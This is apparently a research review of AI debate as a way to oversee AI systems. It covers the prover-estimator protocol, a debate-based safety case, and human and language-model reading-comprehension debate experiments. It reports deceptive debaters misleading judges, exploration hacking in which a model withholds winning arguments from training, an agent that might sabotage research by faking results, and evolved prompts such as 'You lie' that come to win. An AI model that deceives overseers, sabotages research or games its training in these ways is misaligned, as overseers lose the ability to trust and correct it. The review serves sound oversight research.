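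If Alice has no stable argument for a true answer, the protocol tends to reject the answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard this as erring on the side of safety, because the protocol can't distinguish a true answer with an unstable argument from a false one. A developer can also tell from Alice's average reward whether training has worked. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could use a computer proof checker for mathematical subclaims and save the protocol for questions that depend on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

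The first version of the paper had an error in its main theorem. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found it and corrected it by changing the definition of stability. They are co-authors of the July 2026 revision. The old definition limited errors in the probability of each subclaim given the others, while the new one limits errors in its overall probability.

### Whether this solves the original problem

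*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) presented the first version to other alignment researchers. Beth Barnes replied that she was impressed by the technical work but didn't think it should change people's minds much about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She also thought it was a bit misleading for the paper's title to say that it avoids obfuscation.

Even without the new protocol, a judge could keep out false arguments by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. Barnes thought the difficulty was doing this without also rejecting honest arguments that are long and fragile. She didn't think the new protocol solved the examples from 2020, and pointed out that the stability condition excludes any argument in which errors can accumulate.

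Irving agreed that the result shouldn't greatly change people's views on this. The post acknowledged that it was unclear whether most questions have stable arguments in practice. Brown-Cohen and Irving reported a proof that such arguments exist when there is enough independent evidence for the truth, but someone would still have to judge whether the evidence was independent.

Jacob Pfau of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from advanced AI, was more positive. He suggested that most people who knew about obfuscated arguments had not realised that these arguments need not make debate accept false answers, even if they stop it from accepting some true ones. He thought the result should be significant news to those people.

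Barnes saw some reasons for hope. Her 2020 recipe might not work for every false claim, and the honest debaters in the physics experiments might have done better with more independent lines of evidence. A protocol might also be able to recognise when debaters understand an argument well enough to know which part would contain an error.

Another commenter asked what would happen if Alice knew where the flaw was and Bob didn't. Irving answered that the theory assumes both have the same knowledge and methods, as two copies of one model would. If Alice were a stronger or very different model, she could make arguments that Bob had no defence against.

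### What a developer would still have to show

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what else a developer would need before relying on debate. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. The paper's example is an AI agent that does AI research inside a company and might sabotage it, for instance by faking results. The agent works in a data centre with no outside connection for perhaps 12 hours at a time and then returns something like a research paper.

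The developer would have to defend four claims:

1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game about as well as possible.
2. An agent that plays this well gives wrong answers only rarely.
3. Its error rate stays low while it is in use, because debate training continues.
4. The few remaining errors can't add up to an unacceptable outcome.

The prover-estimator theorem mainly supports the second claim, and only for stable arguments. Buhl and colleagues left the space for evidence of stability blank because they didn't yet know how to provide any. The protocol also lacks cross-examination, so a debater could use a word in different senses in different subclaims, as the dishonest debaters did with icebergs.

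The first claim has a different weakness, known as exploration hacking. A model might avoid trying certain winning arguments so that training never reinforces them. For example, it might hold back counterarguments to keep people from learning about them. Buhl and colleagues had several ideas for detecting this but no reliable method.

The people who judge the final claims must also be reliable. Random mistakes should average out over training, but if judges share a bias, the agent would learn to exploit it. The theorems offer little help here because they treat human judgements as defining the correct answer, as Zhang, Foster and Sedoc point out in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026). They instead model a person who makes mistakes while checking a single AI system's argument. Each extra check then makes both false and true claims less likely to pass. If a person gets each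 check right 95% of the time, a true claim has about a 36% chance of passing all 20 of 20 checks.

Buhl and colleagues concluded that the overall argument was "not that strong with current techniques". Even a complete version would apply only to uses where a few errors can do little harm.

### Tests with language models

*When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) describes its experiment as the first full test of prover-estimator debate with trained language models. Both debaters started as copies of Llama-3.2-1B, a small model with about a billion parameters, and argued over multiple-choice questions about long texts. Larger models replaced the human judge and voted on whether claims were true.

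The training ran for up to 100 rounds. After each round, training moved Bob's probabilities closer to the larger models' verdicts. Alice trained only every fifth round, with rewards for finding Bob's mistakes and for reaching correct answers. Bob trained more often because the theory assumes that he has time to adapt to whatever strategy Alice is using.

The training did not produce truthful reasoning. The debaters either learned to exploit Bob's weaknesses or settled into play that gave the judge no useful information. Guan and Hou concluded that ordinary training may not lead to honest play even when a game rewards honesty in theory, and they argued that the small scale of their experiment did not fully explain the failure.

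The result is only weak evidence against the training claim, because the models were tiny by 2026 standards and Bob sometimes failed to state a valid probability even before training. The experiment also departed from the theory by training Bob directly on the larger models' verdicts about subclaims instead of on the opposite of Alice's reward. The training failed even though this change should have made Bob's task easier.

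The experiment also doesn't show whether language models run into obfuscated arguments. No published experiment up to December 2026 appears to have tested this directly. In the 2025 discussion, Irving said experiments since the original paper had been too weak in various ways to detect the problem. Barnes wanted fewer, deeper debates, with well-trained judges and a target of getting the answer right almost every time.

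Pfau suggested asking whether a particular textbook uses one theorem to prove another, with the proof visible only to the debaters. A dishonest debater could describe a different but valid proof, so the honest debater would have to explain why a textbook would be unlikely to use it. Most of the experiments researchers have run instead use questions about a story, which an honest debater can often settle by quoting a line.

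## Reading-comprehension debates argued by people

Experimenters can create an information gap by having the debaters read a long story that the judge hasn't read. Debaters can describe the plot however they like, but the judge knows that any sentence they quote is in the story. Quotations therefore serve the same purpose as the revealed pixels in the MNIST game, except that debaters can also explain quotations or twist their meaning.

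### Sentences in place of pixels

Perez, Karamcheti and colleagues (2019), in *Finding Generalizable Evidence by Learning to Convince Q&A Models*, applied the pixel game to text with almost no changes. They assigned one program to each possible answer to a multiple-choice question about a passage. The programs could only pick sentences from the passage to persuade a judge, a language model trained on such questions, to choose their answer. The questions came from RACE and DREAM, two collections of English exams for Chinese students.

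The researchers then tested the chosen sentences on people. Each person saw a RACE question, its four possible answers and a single sentence picked to support one of them.

| What people saw | Chose the supported answer when it was right | Chose the supported answer when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No sentence | 52.5% | 15.8% |
| Sentence picked by the best program | 74.6% | 31.1% |
| Sentence picked by a person | 75.1% | 30.4% |

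Perez and colleagues concluded that right answers are easier to support than wrong ones. This fits the central claim, but much of the difference existed before people saw the program's sentence, because they could often guess the right answer from the question alone. The sentence increased how often people chose the answer it supported by 22 percentage points for right answers and 15 for wrong ones.

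In another test, people saw the sentences chosen by all the competing programs together, about three of the 18 sentences in a typical RACE passage. With the best programs' selections, they answered 73.2% of questions correctly, compared with 52.5% without the passage and 82.3% with all of it. On DREAM, they answered 83.8% correctly with the best program's selections, compared with 93.0% with the full passage.

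Competition may not be the reason for this. When people picked a similar number of useful sentences without defending an answer, readers scored 73.5% on RACE and 82.3% on DREAM, about the same as with the competing programs. The reruns of the pixel game on ordinary MNIST had a similar result, with a single adviser helping the frozen judge as much as two opponents did.

### The QuALITY questions

A judge can read an 18-sentence passage in a minute or two and hardly needs debaters to explain it. *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021) supplied much longer texts, averaging about 5,000 words and punctuation marks. The dataset, made at New York University, has 6,737 multiple-choice questions about 381 texts, most of them science fiction stories from the 1950s to the 1970s.

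The question writers had read the whole text, and the researchers paid them extra for hard questions. To find out which questions were hard, the researchers gave five other people 40 seconds to skim or search the text, then five more seconds to answer. A question counted as hard if most of these five got it wrong but readers with unlimited time agreed on the right answer, and half of the questions met this standard.

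When three new readers answered with unlimited time, their majority choice was right on 93.5% of all questions and 89.1% of the hard ones. Those figures are a rough upper limit on the accuracy of a judge who learns about the story only from debaters. Not every hard question requires understanding the whole plot. In about a fifth of their ratings of hard questions, readers said a sentence or two of context was enough.

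### Written arguments that didn't help

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), from the same university, ran the first debate experiment on these questions in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*. They reduced each question's choices to the right answer and one tempting wrong answer. They hired 14 writers, who argued for an assigned answer in up to 500 characters and attached one to three quotations. Writers earned ten cents each time a judge chose a right answer they had defended and fifty cents each time a judge chose a wrong answer they had defended, because wrong answers are harder to defend.

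The 194 judges, recruited on Mechanical Turk, had 90 seconds per question, during which they could search the full story. Three judges answered each question in each of three conditions. The accuracy ranges below cover different ways of selecting the wrong answer option.

| What judges saw | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|
| Story only | 62.5–70.2% |
| Story and both sides' quotations | 72.3–74.0% |
| Story, quotations and arguments | 67.7–71.7% |

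The quotations helped, but adding the arguments did not. In a survey of 91 judges, nearly a quarter said they mistrusted the arguments and ignored them. Lack of time doesn't seem to explain the result, because changing the limit between 60, 90 and 120 seconds made almost no difference in pilot tests.

The writers had worked independently, so nobody pointed out the flaws in false arguments. The 2018 case for debate depends on such refutation. Parrish and colleagues suggested that debate might need more than one turn, and tried adding a second.

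In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), ten writers replied to the arguments from the first study. The researchers tried out 32 judges and kept the best 16. The judges had up to five minutes with the story for each judgement, and could abstain. They gave one verdict after the opening arguments and another after the replies. For comparison, the judges also assessed questions with the story and quotations but no arguments.

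The researchers set the payments so that abstaining was the best choice for a judge less than 60% sure, and later raised this threshold to 75%. The table shows the final verdicts.

| Abstaining pays below | Arguments and replies shown | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% confidence | No | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% |
| 60% confidence | Yes | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% |
| 75% confidence | No | 66.7% | 13.7% | 19.6% |
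| 75% confidence | Yes | 64.7% | 13.3% | 22.0% |

None of the differences between judging with and without arguments was statistically significant. Poor writing probably doesn't explain this, because when the researchers read a sample, they rated the arguments and replies above 7 out of 10 on average and found that 85% to 90% of the replies clearly addressed the argument they were meant to rebut. But they noticed that some questions, such as those about a story's mood, were open to debate, which left an honest debater with no decisive fact to point to.

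### Live debates with a judge who asks questions

Michael and colleagues, also at New York University, kept the question set but changed almost everything else. They recruited 19 people to debate and judge, including 12 undergraduates from the university's debate team. Judges couldn't see the story at all. The researchers used only hard questions about science fiction. Every reader with unlimited time had answered these questions correctly, and each question required more than a sentence or two of context.

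The debaters wrote their opening statements at the same time, then took turns. Each turn could contain up to 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of quotations. The software highlighted quotes that matched the story word for word, so debaters couldn't pass off invented dialogue as a real quote, though they could still misdescribe a scene.

After each round, the judge stated how likely each answer was, and could ask questions or demand a particular passage. The judge also decided when to stop. If p is the final probability that the judge gave the right answer and t is the number of times they chose to continue, then:

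judge's score = log₂ p − 0.05t

A judge who said 50% and stopped at once scored −1. Continuing for another round took 0.05 off the judge's score, which was worthwhile on average for a judge who was 90% sure if the round would make them 92% sure. Each debater's score was the logarithm of the probability that the judge gave to their answer. When one debater's score rose, the other's fell, but not by the same amount, so the game was not strictly zero-sum.

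In consultancy, the adviser was assigned a wrong answer half the time. The adviser could write and quote twice as much per turn as a single debater, to match the total for two debaters. The researchers ran both debate and consultancy with people and with GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, as the arguers, and the judges were always human.

| | Sessions | Judge accuracy | Average rounds | Judge's average score |
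|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate between people | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | −0.89 |
| Consultancy with a person | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | −1.24 |
| Debate between copies of GPT-4 | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | −1.20 |
| Consultancy with GPT-4 | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | −1.16 |

Almost all judges began a debate with confidence close to 50%, so they knew very little without the debaters' help. From the debaters' ratings of the questions, Michael and colleagues estimated that even perfect judging would reach only about 92.5% accuracy, because some questions were ambiguous or had a wrong answer marked as correct. Debate closed most of the gap between guessing and that ceiling. Debates between people were also the only sessions in which the average judge scored better than they would have by answering 50% and stopping immediately.

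Michael and colleagues report that debates were 68% as long as consultancies. That figure matches the ratio of rounds, but debaters wrote more per round. Multiplying the averages suggests that they wrote only about a tenth less text in total. The difference in evidence was larger, with debaters revealing 3.5% of the story on average and consultants 5.8%.

One story, *The Cool War*, shows what an opponent can add. The question was why Pashkov, a Russian spy, sells weapons to some Cubans. The right answer is that he wants to use them as scapegoats. The wrong answer, that he wants them to cause trouble for the Americans, can be supported with a good quotation, since Pashkov tells the Cubans, "We favor any disturbance close to the United States."

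After one round of debate, the judge was 70% confident in the wrong answer. The honest debater then quoted a later scene, in which Pashkov leaves an invoice he took from the Cubans in a stolen car, and the judge became 99% confident in the right answer. In a consultancy on the same question, the dishonest consultant kept returning to the line about the United States. When the judge asked for evidence on the other side, the consultant mentioned that the Cubans were arrested but not that Pashkov had planted the invoice. After 11 turns, the judge picked the wrong answer with 60% confidence. The researchers chose this story for its clear contrast, so it isn't typical.

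### How firm the ten-point gap is

The difference between 84% and 74% is only just statistically significant (p = 0.04, and 0.049 after allowing for differences between judges). The comparison also wasn't perfectly controlled, because the researchers began collecting debates in February 2023 but didn't introduce consultancy until June, when the participants already had months of practice at debating and judging debates.

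The gap also depends on how often the consultant lies. Dishonest human consultants fooled the judge 40% of the time. If half the consultants were dishonest, an overall accuracy of 74% means judges were right about 88% of the time when the consultant was honest. At those rates, debate would do better than consultancy only if consultants defended wrong answers in more than about one session in seven. This is a rough estimate, because judges would probably be more trusting of a consultant who rarely lied.

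*Open consultancy* is a proposed setup in which the adviser chooses which answer to defend and is trained to be as convincing as possible. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes this as a cleaner comparison for debate, because the adviser has no opponent but doesn't have to argue for something false. Michael and colleagues did not test it.

When GPT-4 argued instead of people, debate had no advantage over consultancy. The model quoted less than half as much per round as people did, and about a third of what it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations. It was also bad at deceiving judges, who were right 87% of the time when the GPT-4 consultant defended a wrong answer but only 74% of the time when it defended the right one. The researchers thought that clumsy lies gave the model away, while judges who found no lie might still have doubts.

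Judges' accuracy in debate rose from 78% when GPT-4 argued to 84% when skilled people did, while their accuracy in consultancy fell from 80% to 74%. "Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts" describes this pattern as promising because, if it continued, debate would become more valuable as AI systems got better at arguing. But two levels of skill are weak evidence of a trend, and neither GPT-4 result differed significantly from the results with people. GPT-4's training to be helpful and honest may also have made it a worse liar than its general ability would suggest.

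### Why judges got it wrong

The researchers read every session between people in which the judge chose the wrong answer, and noted one or more causes for each. Each format had only about 25 such sessions, so one session accounts for about four percentage points.

| Cause of the wrong verdict | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Judge couldn't get key evidence from a dishonest consultant | – | 52% |
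| Honest side failed to use important evidence | 46% | 20% |
| Judge missed a clear argument from the honest side | 38% | 20% |
| Dishonest side appealed to a mistaken intuition | 29% | 24% |
| Judge stopped after one round | 25% | 8% |
| Debaters didn't respond to each other | 21% | 0% |

The main problem in consultancy would probably get worse with a more capable adviser, who could hide evidence better. Many of the errors in debate look easier to fix. For example, a judge who stops after one round hasn't heard any replies, and the rules could require another round. More skilled debaters would overlook less evidence, though a more skilled dishonest debater might find new ways to mislead the judge.

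Judges were too confident in their final verdicts. When they were at least 95% sure after a debate between people, they were right only 88% of the time. They also varied in skill, and the best two made no mistakes in a combined 36 debates. Samuel Bowman, who worked on all the New York University studies, found the overall result both reassuring and worrying. In a 2023 talk to alignment researchers, *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, he pointed out that judges still confidently chose the wrong answer on 6% or 7% of questions after months of practice and discussion.

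### Why this study succeeded when the earlier ones failed

Michael and colleagues suggested three reasons why debate had worked this time, but didn't test any of them separately.

One possible explanation for the different results is that debaters in the live debates always had to expect another round, whereas a writer in the 2022 studies could make a false claim knowing they would never have to defend it. The live debates averaged only 2.7 rounds, so if length mattered, it may have been because the judge could always ask for another round.

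They also thought that letting judges ask questions helped. In their pilot debates without this option, judges sometimes had basic misunderstandings that nobody cleared up. But in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), a later study in which language models debated before human judges, the judges were equally accurate whether they could intervene or only read a finished transcript, so questions from the judge are probably not essential.

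The remaining suggestion, hiding the story from judges, is the most plausible of the three. Judges in the 2022 studies could search the text themselves and answered about two-thirds of the questions correctly without any help, so they had less to gain from the debaters and could ignore them. Judges who can't see the story have to rely on what the debaters tell them.

The studies also measured different things, so their results don't contradict each other. Parrish and colleagues compared quotations plus arguments with quotations alone, and found that the arguments added nothing. Michael and colleagues compared two opposing advisers with a single adviser, and found that the opponent helped. They didn't test judges who saw both sides' quotations without the arguments, so much of the benefit may have come from seeing evidence chosen by both sides, as in the pixel game, and not from the exchange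 of arguments. The amount of evidence can't explain the benefit, since single advisers revealed more of the story than debaters did.

### What a hidden story can test

These debates provide better evidence for the central claim than the pixel game did, because the dishonest debaters could invent explanations and had to keep them consistent under attack. They were experienced and wanted to win, but they usually lost. Michael and colleagues warned that their debaters might have missed strong dishonest strategies, so the result provides little evidence about the equilibrium claim, which concerns the best possible play. The study did not test the training or strength claims, since nobody trained a model by debate.

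OpenAI's physics debates had also used free text, but dishonest debaters often avoided being caught. Verified quotes probably account for part of the difference, since no quotation can show a layperson which step in an argument about floating ice is wrong. Michael and colleagues reported no significant trouble with obfuscated arguments, but a dishonest debater has little opportunity to build one when a few quotations can settle the question.

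The stories offer only a mild test of the short-debate claim. Judges could usually decide after seeing 3.5% of the text, which is encouraging, but the full text is not a very large tree of arguments. Someone could read it in under an hour, and at 500 quoted characters per round, the debaters could reveal all of it in about 55 rounds. Bowman pointed out that a judge in a long enough debate could ignore the arguments and just read the story.

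Judges in these experiments also had the skill to understand the information they lacked. Bowman acknowledged that his group's approach would fail on questions where even the simplest argument for the right answer is too complex for any human judge to follow, and that the 2018 proposal was meant to handle such questions.

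## Reading-comprehension debates argued by language models

When Michael and colleagues had GPT-4 argue over hidden stories, debate helped human judges no more than consultancy did. A few months later, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), a larger study by Akbir Khan, John Hughes and colleagues, found a clear advantage for debate. Language models did all the arguing, and both models and people served as judges. Because the debaters were models, the researchers could vary their skill and see how the verdicts changed.

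The team settled on hidden stories after other set-ups had failed. On nine of ten standard tests with nothing hidden, GPT-4 was less accurate when it judged debates between copies of itself than when it answered alone with the best ordinary prompt. The results below therefore come from a setting that the team chose partly because debate worked there.

### How the debates ran

The debaters included OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo and Anthropic's Claude 2.1 and Claude 1.3. GPT-4-Turbo, the strongest of them, argued in the main comparison and was also the main judge, so the debaters and judge there had the same general ability and differed only in whether they had read the story.

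The questions were an even stricter selection from QuALITY's hard set. Each debater defended either the right answer or the most tempting wrong one.

A debate lasted three rounds. In each round, both debaters wrote up to 150 words at the same time, seeing only what the other had written in earlier rounds. They were prompted to make a case in the first round, attack the opponent's case in the second and answer criticism in the third. A consultant could write 300 words per round, so debates and consultancies had the same total limit of 900 words.

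As in the debates between people, software checked every quotation against the story. Here it also labelled each one verified or unverified, and the team instructed judges to trust only verified quotes. The wording had to be firm for model judges, because under an early prompt they gave as much weight to unverified quotes as to verified ones. They also favoured longer arguments and sometimes changed their verdict when the two answers swapped places, so the team enforced the word limits strictly and had the models judge every debate in both orders.

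Debaters defending a wrong answer often conceded, probably because their training had encouraged honesty. A concession reveals the right answer to the judge, so it makes debate look more accurate than it is. To reduce concessions, the team gave both debaters the same prompt, never told either one that its answer was wrong, and chose prompts that won debates rather than prompts that raised accuracy.

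### Raising persuasiveness without training

The main way of strengthening a debater was best-of-N sampling, in which the debater writes N drafts of its argument and a second model picks the one most likely to convince a judge. Like the judge, this second model hasn't read the story. It sees each draft next to a one-line placeholder for the opponent's argument and estimates the chance that the draft's side is right. The main comparison used 16 drafts, and using 32 brought no further gain for GPT-4-Turbo.

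In the other method, critique, a model that had read the story wrote several criticisms of a draft, another model chose the most helpful one, and the debater revised its argument. This improved debaters less than best-of-N did. Khan and colleagues inferred that writing a useful criticism is harder for these models than recognising a good argument.

To measure the effect, the team used Elo ratings, which come from chess. If two debaters have ratings E₁ and E₂, then:

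first debater's expected win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400))

Two debaters with equal ratings each have a 50% chance of winning. A debater rated 100 points higher than its opponent should win 64% of the time, and one rated 400 points higher should win 91% of the time.

The team held a tournament among 20 debaters made from four base models with different numbers of drafts and critiques. Each debater played four opponents and argued both sides of 291 questions. The team fixed the rating of the plain version of Claude 2.1 at zero. On that scale, GPT-4-Turbo choosing from 16 drafts scored 141 across the model judges, and GPT-3.5-Turbo choosing from 16 drafts scored −60.

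"Persuasive" in this study means only that a debater wins often, whichever side it has to defend. Calculating the ratings doesn't require knowing the right answers, so a developer could also use them on questions that nobody can answer.

### What the judges got right

The table shows judge accuracy with GPT-4-Turbo choosing from 16 drafts as debater or consultant.

| | GPT-4-Turbo as judge | Human judges |
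|---|---|---|
| Direct judging | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |
| Judge who has read the story | 92.5% | At least 89% (estimate) |

The human results come from 21 paid judges, who gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions. Debate's advantage over consultancy was statistically significant both when judges read finished transcripts (p = 0.001) and, more narrowly, when they could ask questions (p = 0.048). The 60% for direct judging is a rougher comparison because it comes from a separate set of 24 questions.

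Debate closed about 60% of the accuracy gap between a model judge that had not read the story and one that had. It clearly beat direct judging, which meets Kenton and colleagues' standard. The human judges came closer than the model judge to the accuracy of someone who had read the story.

Debate beat consultancy in the team's first trial with human judges, which used a version of GPT-4 without best-of-N sampling. The sampling therefore doesn't explain why debate worked here when it hadn't for Michael and colleagues. Better prompts may be part of the reason. The GPT-4 debaters in the earlier study quoted little and often repeated themselves, while this team prompted its debaters to use new quotations and attack the opponent's case directly.

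Khan and colleagues read every session in which a person chose the wrong answer. In 67% of the failed debates, the honest debater had chosen poor quotes, often missing a line in the story that would have settled the question. In 74% of the failed consultancies, the judge couldn't get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. Debates and consultancies between people had failed in much the same ways. The team concluded that the debaters limited accuracy more than the judges did.

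Several people judged each question, each reading a newly generated debate. Combining their votes, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy from 88% to between 95% and 98%. It is unclear how much of this gain came from cancelling out judges' mistakes and how much from cancelling out weak performances by the honest debater.

The judges were also more cautious than those in the New York University debates. They gave 65% of their verdicts with at least 75% confidence, and 94% of those verdicts were right. Model judges, by contrast, were overconfident.

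### Better debaters, better verdicts

To find out how persuasiveness affects accuracy, the team had each debater from the tournament argue against a copy of itself on 400 new questions. The higher a debater's rating, the more often the GPT-4-Turbo judge chose the right answer. In consultancy, the judge became less accurate as the consultants became more persuasive.

When two copies of a better debater argue, the copy defending the wrong answer has also improved, so the improvements could cancel out. The team therefore gave each debater two further ratings, one for defending right answers and one for defending wrong ones. Debaters were more persuasive when defending the right answer, and this advantage grew as their overall rating rose.

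In consultancy, choosing among more drafts helped dishonest consultants more than honest ones. Khan and colleagues suggested that the models already argued well for right answers, so extra drafts mostly helped them find deceptive arguments. The consultant had no opponent to expose these arguments, and the judge didn't know whether the consultant was honest.

These findings support the central claim for questions about hidden stories. If lying were as easy as refuting a lie, both sides would have gained equally from greater skill. The findings are also encouraging for the training claim. Training would reward debaters for winning, and here the debaters that won more also led judges to the truth more often. But choosing among 16 drafts is a mild form of optimisation, and training could find ways of misleading a judge that none of those drafts contained.

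The trend also combines improvements from stronger base models with improvements from generating more drafts or critiques. The base model had the larger effect on a debater's rating, so much of the rise in accuracy may come from comparing GPT-4-Turbo with weaker models. When the team replaced the model that selected the drafts with one whose preferences differed from the judge's, accuracy fell and was less closely linked to persuasiveness.

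The evidence for the trend is weaker with human judges. Across the team's trials with various GPT-4 debaters, accuracy in debates without questions from the judge stayed between 86% and 92%, whether or not the debaters chose among drafts. Two weaker debaters, based on Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo, led to lower accuracy, but those debates used different questions. The two debaters' results were very similar, although model judges had rated them 139 points apart. The team took this as a sign that different things persuade people and models.

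Honest debaters may also have had an advantage because these models were reluctant to lie or unpractised at it. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) reports the pattern in its title for subjective questions, where it couldn't measure judge accuracy. The same tendency would help an honest debater that has read the story and knows which answer is right. Khan and colleagues acknowledged that debate might work less well with models that are willing to deceive. They also described their result as only weak evidence for the equilibrium claim, because their debaters were far from playing as well as possible.

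### How much the checked quotes explain

To see what quotations contributed, the team ran debates and consultancies in which GPT-4-Turbo could use only quotations, only arguments, or both. The judge was least accurate with arguments alone, because dishonest debaters could lie more easily. It was most accurate with quotations alone, so adding arguments to the quotations lowered its accuracy overall.

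Parrish and colleagues had found something similar with people. For the 2018 proposal to work, the arguments must help too, because most hard questions require debaters to explain something that a quotation can't show.

Another test changed only the labels on the quotes. Accuracy was high when the team marked the dishonest debater's real quotes as unverified, and low when it marked the honest debater's quotes that way. Human judges also relied on quotes, and 13 of the 16 who answered a survey said they mostly used them to decide.

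Better quoting may also explain part of the link between persuasiveness and accuracy. Stronger debaters used longer verified quotes and made up fewer quotes. If quotes tend to support the correct answer, a debater that quotes more reliably will help the judge even if its reasoning is no better.

Checked quotes explain only part of the result, because consultants had the same quote checker and still became more misleading as they improved. An opponent can supply the passage that a dishonest consultant leaves out, as with *The Cool War*. The experiment shows that an opponent helps, though mainly by bringing out evidence the judge can trust.

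Khan and colleagues expected debate in other domains to need a similar source of evidence, such as experimental data in physics or simulators in mathematics. Without one, they wrote, a dishonest debater could invent a story in which its answer was right.

### Whether longer debates helped

The team also ran debates of up to six rounds with language models as judges. Accuracy was highest after one or two rounds. With more rounds, GPT-4-Turbo stayed about as accurate, while GPT-3.5-Turbo became clearly less accurate. The team used three rounds in its other experiments because debaters needed that many to attack each other's arguments and respond.

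The debaters wrote their first-round arguments without seeing each other's, so a one-round debate contains no refutation. If later rounds add nothing, the judge is deciding mainly from the opening evidence, and the exchange that is supposed to expose lies has little effect on the decision. This result therefore supports the claim that a short debate can be enough less than it first appears to.

The exchange does seem to have had some effect, since the model that scored drafts rated the dishonest debater's arguments less convincing in later rounds and the honest debater's more convincing. The honest debaters' poor choice of quotes may have kept this shift from improving the verdicts. Human judges might also make better use of long debates. The team didn't test this, but 44% of the judges surveyed wanted more than three rounds.

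The judge also read and weighed the whole transcript, whereas debates in the 2018 design narrow to a single disputed point for the judge to check. The experiment therefore can't show whether a short line of argument can substitute for a very large tree of possible arguments.

Consultancy improved with more rounds. The team suggested that a judge who kept asking questions became less inclined to agree with the consultant.

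### Replications and later work

In *Replicating Increased Truthfulness with AI Debate*, Fleming reran a small version of the experiment with the original code for about $60. The rerun used 40 questions, with GPT-4 Turbo in every role and no selection among drafts.

| Condition | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|
| Direct judging | 40% |
| Consultant defends the wrong answer | 32.5% |
| Consultant defends the right answer | 97.5% |
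| Debate | 82.5% |
| Debate with questions from the judge | 75% |
| Judge who has read the story | 85% |

The two consultancy results average 65%. Fleming gives 57.5%, which is an arithmetic error. The results also show how readily the model judge believed a single adviser, whichever answer the adviser defended.

With 40 questions, the debate figure has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. That is small enough to confirm that debate beat direct judging, but too large to show that debate nearly matched a judge who had read the story. The debaters were all equally skilled, so the rerun doesn't test the effect of persuasiveness.

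*Debate with Sandbagging* did test it, using newer OpenAI models. The judge, GPT-4.1-mini, was more accurate when GPT-5-mini argued than when a copy of GPT-4.1-mini did. Longer debates with more debaters also raised accuracy, unlike in the original study, perhaps because newer models handle long transcripts better. But a single run on 15 questions is too small to settle whether extra rounds help, since one changed verdict moves accuracy by almost seven percentage points.

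Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) compared a wider range of models as debaters and judges in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*. More capable models were better judges, as in the original study, but the debaters' general ability made almost no difference to how often judges were right. The pattern was similar on QuALITY. This result is better than the one for consultancy, where more skilled advisers did more harm, but it doesn't reproduce the finding that stronger debaters make judges more accurate.

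Weaker judges can recognise which debaters are stronger. *Pretraining on the Test Set Is No Longer All You Need* (2025) turned existing test questions into debates, and six of its seven judge models ranked the debaters in the same order. The weakest judge couldn't tell them apart. However, agreement about who argues best doesn't show that the judges chose the right answers.

Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025) did the closest follow-up on the same task in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*. They used a form of evolution to improve the debaters' instructions, starting with 35 short prompts in seven families, such as logic, flattery and deception. They had Qwen 2.5 models debate using these prompts. After each tournament, they dropped the lower-rated half of each family and had a model write variations on the rest. They repeated this for 20 generations.

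In one test with the smallest model, judge accuracy on new questions correlated strongly with a prompt's Elo rating (0.89, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship). But the test used only ten questions and included a family of deliberately bad prompts, for which the researchers kept the losers instead of the winners. Those prompts may account for part of the correlation, since two incompetent debaters give the judge little useful information.

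Reedi and colleagues also evolved prompts by rewarding them for helping the judge reach the right answer instead of for winning. These often did better than prompts selected to win on the questions used for selection, but in ten of the twelve combinations of model size and number of questions, they lost more of their accuracy on new questions. Rewarding persuasion may therefore produce skills that carry over better to new stories.

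In a longer run with 100 questions, logical prompts led for most of the 20 generations, but the family of deceptive prompts, which had started from instructions such as "You lie" and "You invent data", overtook them in the last two. Reedi and colleagues concluded that developers shouldn't reward persuasion alone, because doing so can encourage deception.

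## Expert questions where no text is hidden from the judge

In the story debates, judges lacked only information, but the 2018 proposal was meant for judges who also lack skill. In mathematics or graduate-level chemistry, debaters may have no passage to quote, and the judge has to work out whose reasoning is sound.

### What a weak judge can check

Akbir Khan, whose team ran the story debates between language models, wrote that he could argue plausibly both that the square root of 3 is rational (a fraction of two whole numbers) and that it isn't. A judge who heard only one of these arguments might accept it, whichever it was.

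Suppose Alice argues that the square root of 3 is rational. She writes it as 1 + 7/10 + 3/100 + 2/1,000 and so on, following the digits of 1.732…. Every term is a fraction, and adding two fractions always gives another fraction, so she concludes that the total is a fraction too. A judge who knows school arithmetic can test each statement and find nothing wrong. Her mistake is to apply the rule about adding fractions, which holds only for finite sums, to a sum that never ends.

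Bob, the honest debater, can say so, and add that the same reasoning would make every number a fraction, including pi. That helps a judge who knows that pi isn't one. He can also give the standard proof:

1. Suppose the square root of 3 equals p/q, with p and q sharing no factor. Then p² = 3q², so p² is a multiple of 3.
2. Therefore p is a multiple of 3, and Bob can write it as 3k.
3. Then 9k² = 3q², so q² = 3k², and q is a multiple of 3 as well. This contradicts the first step.

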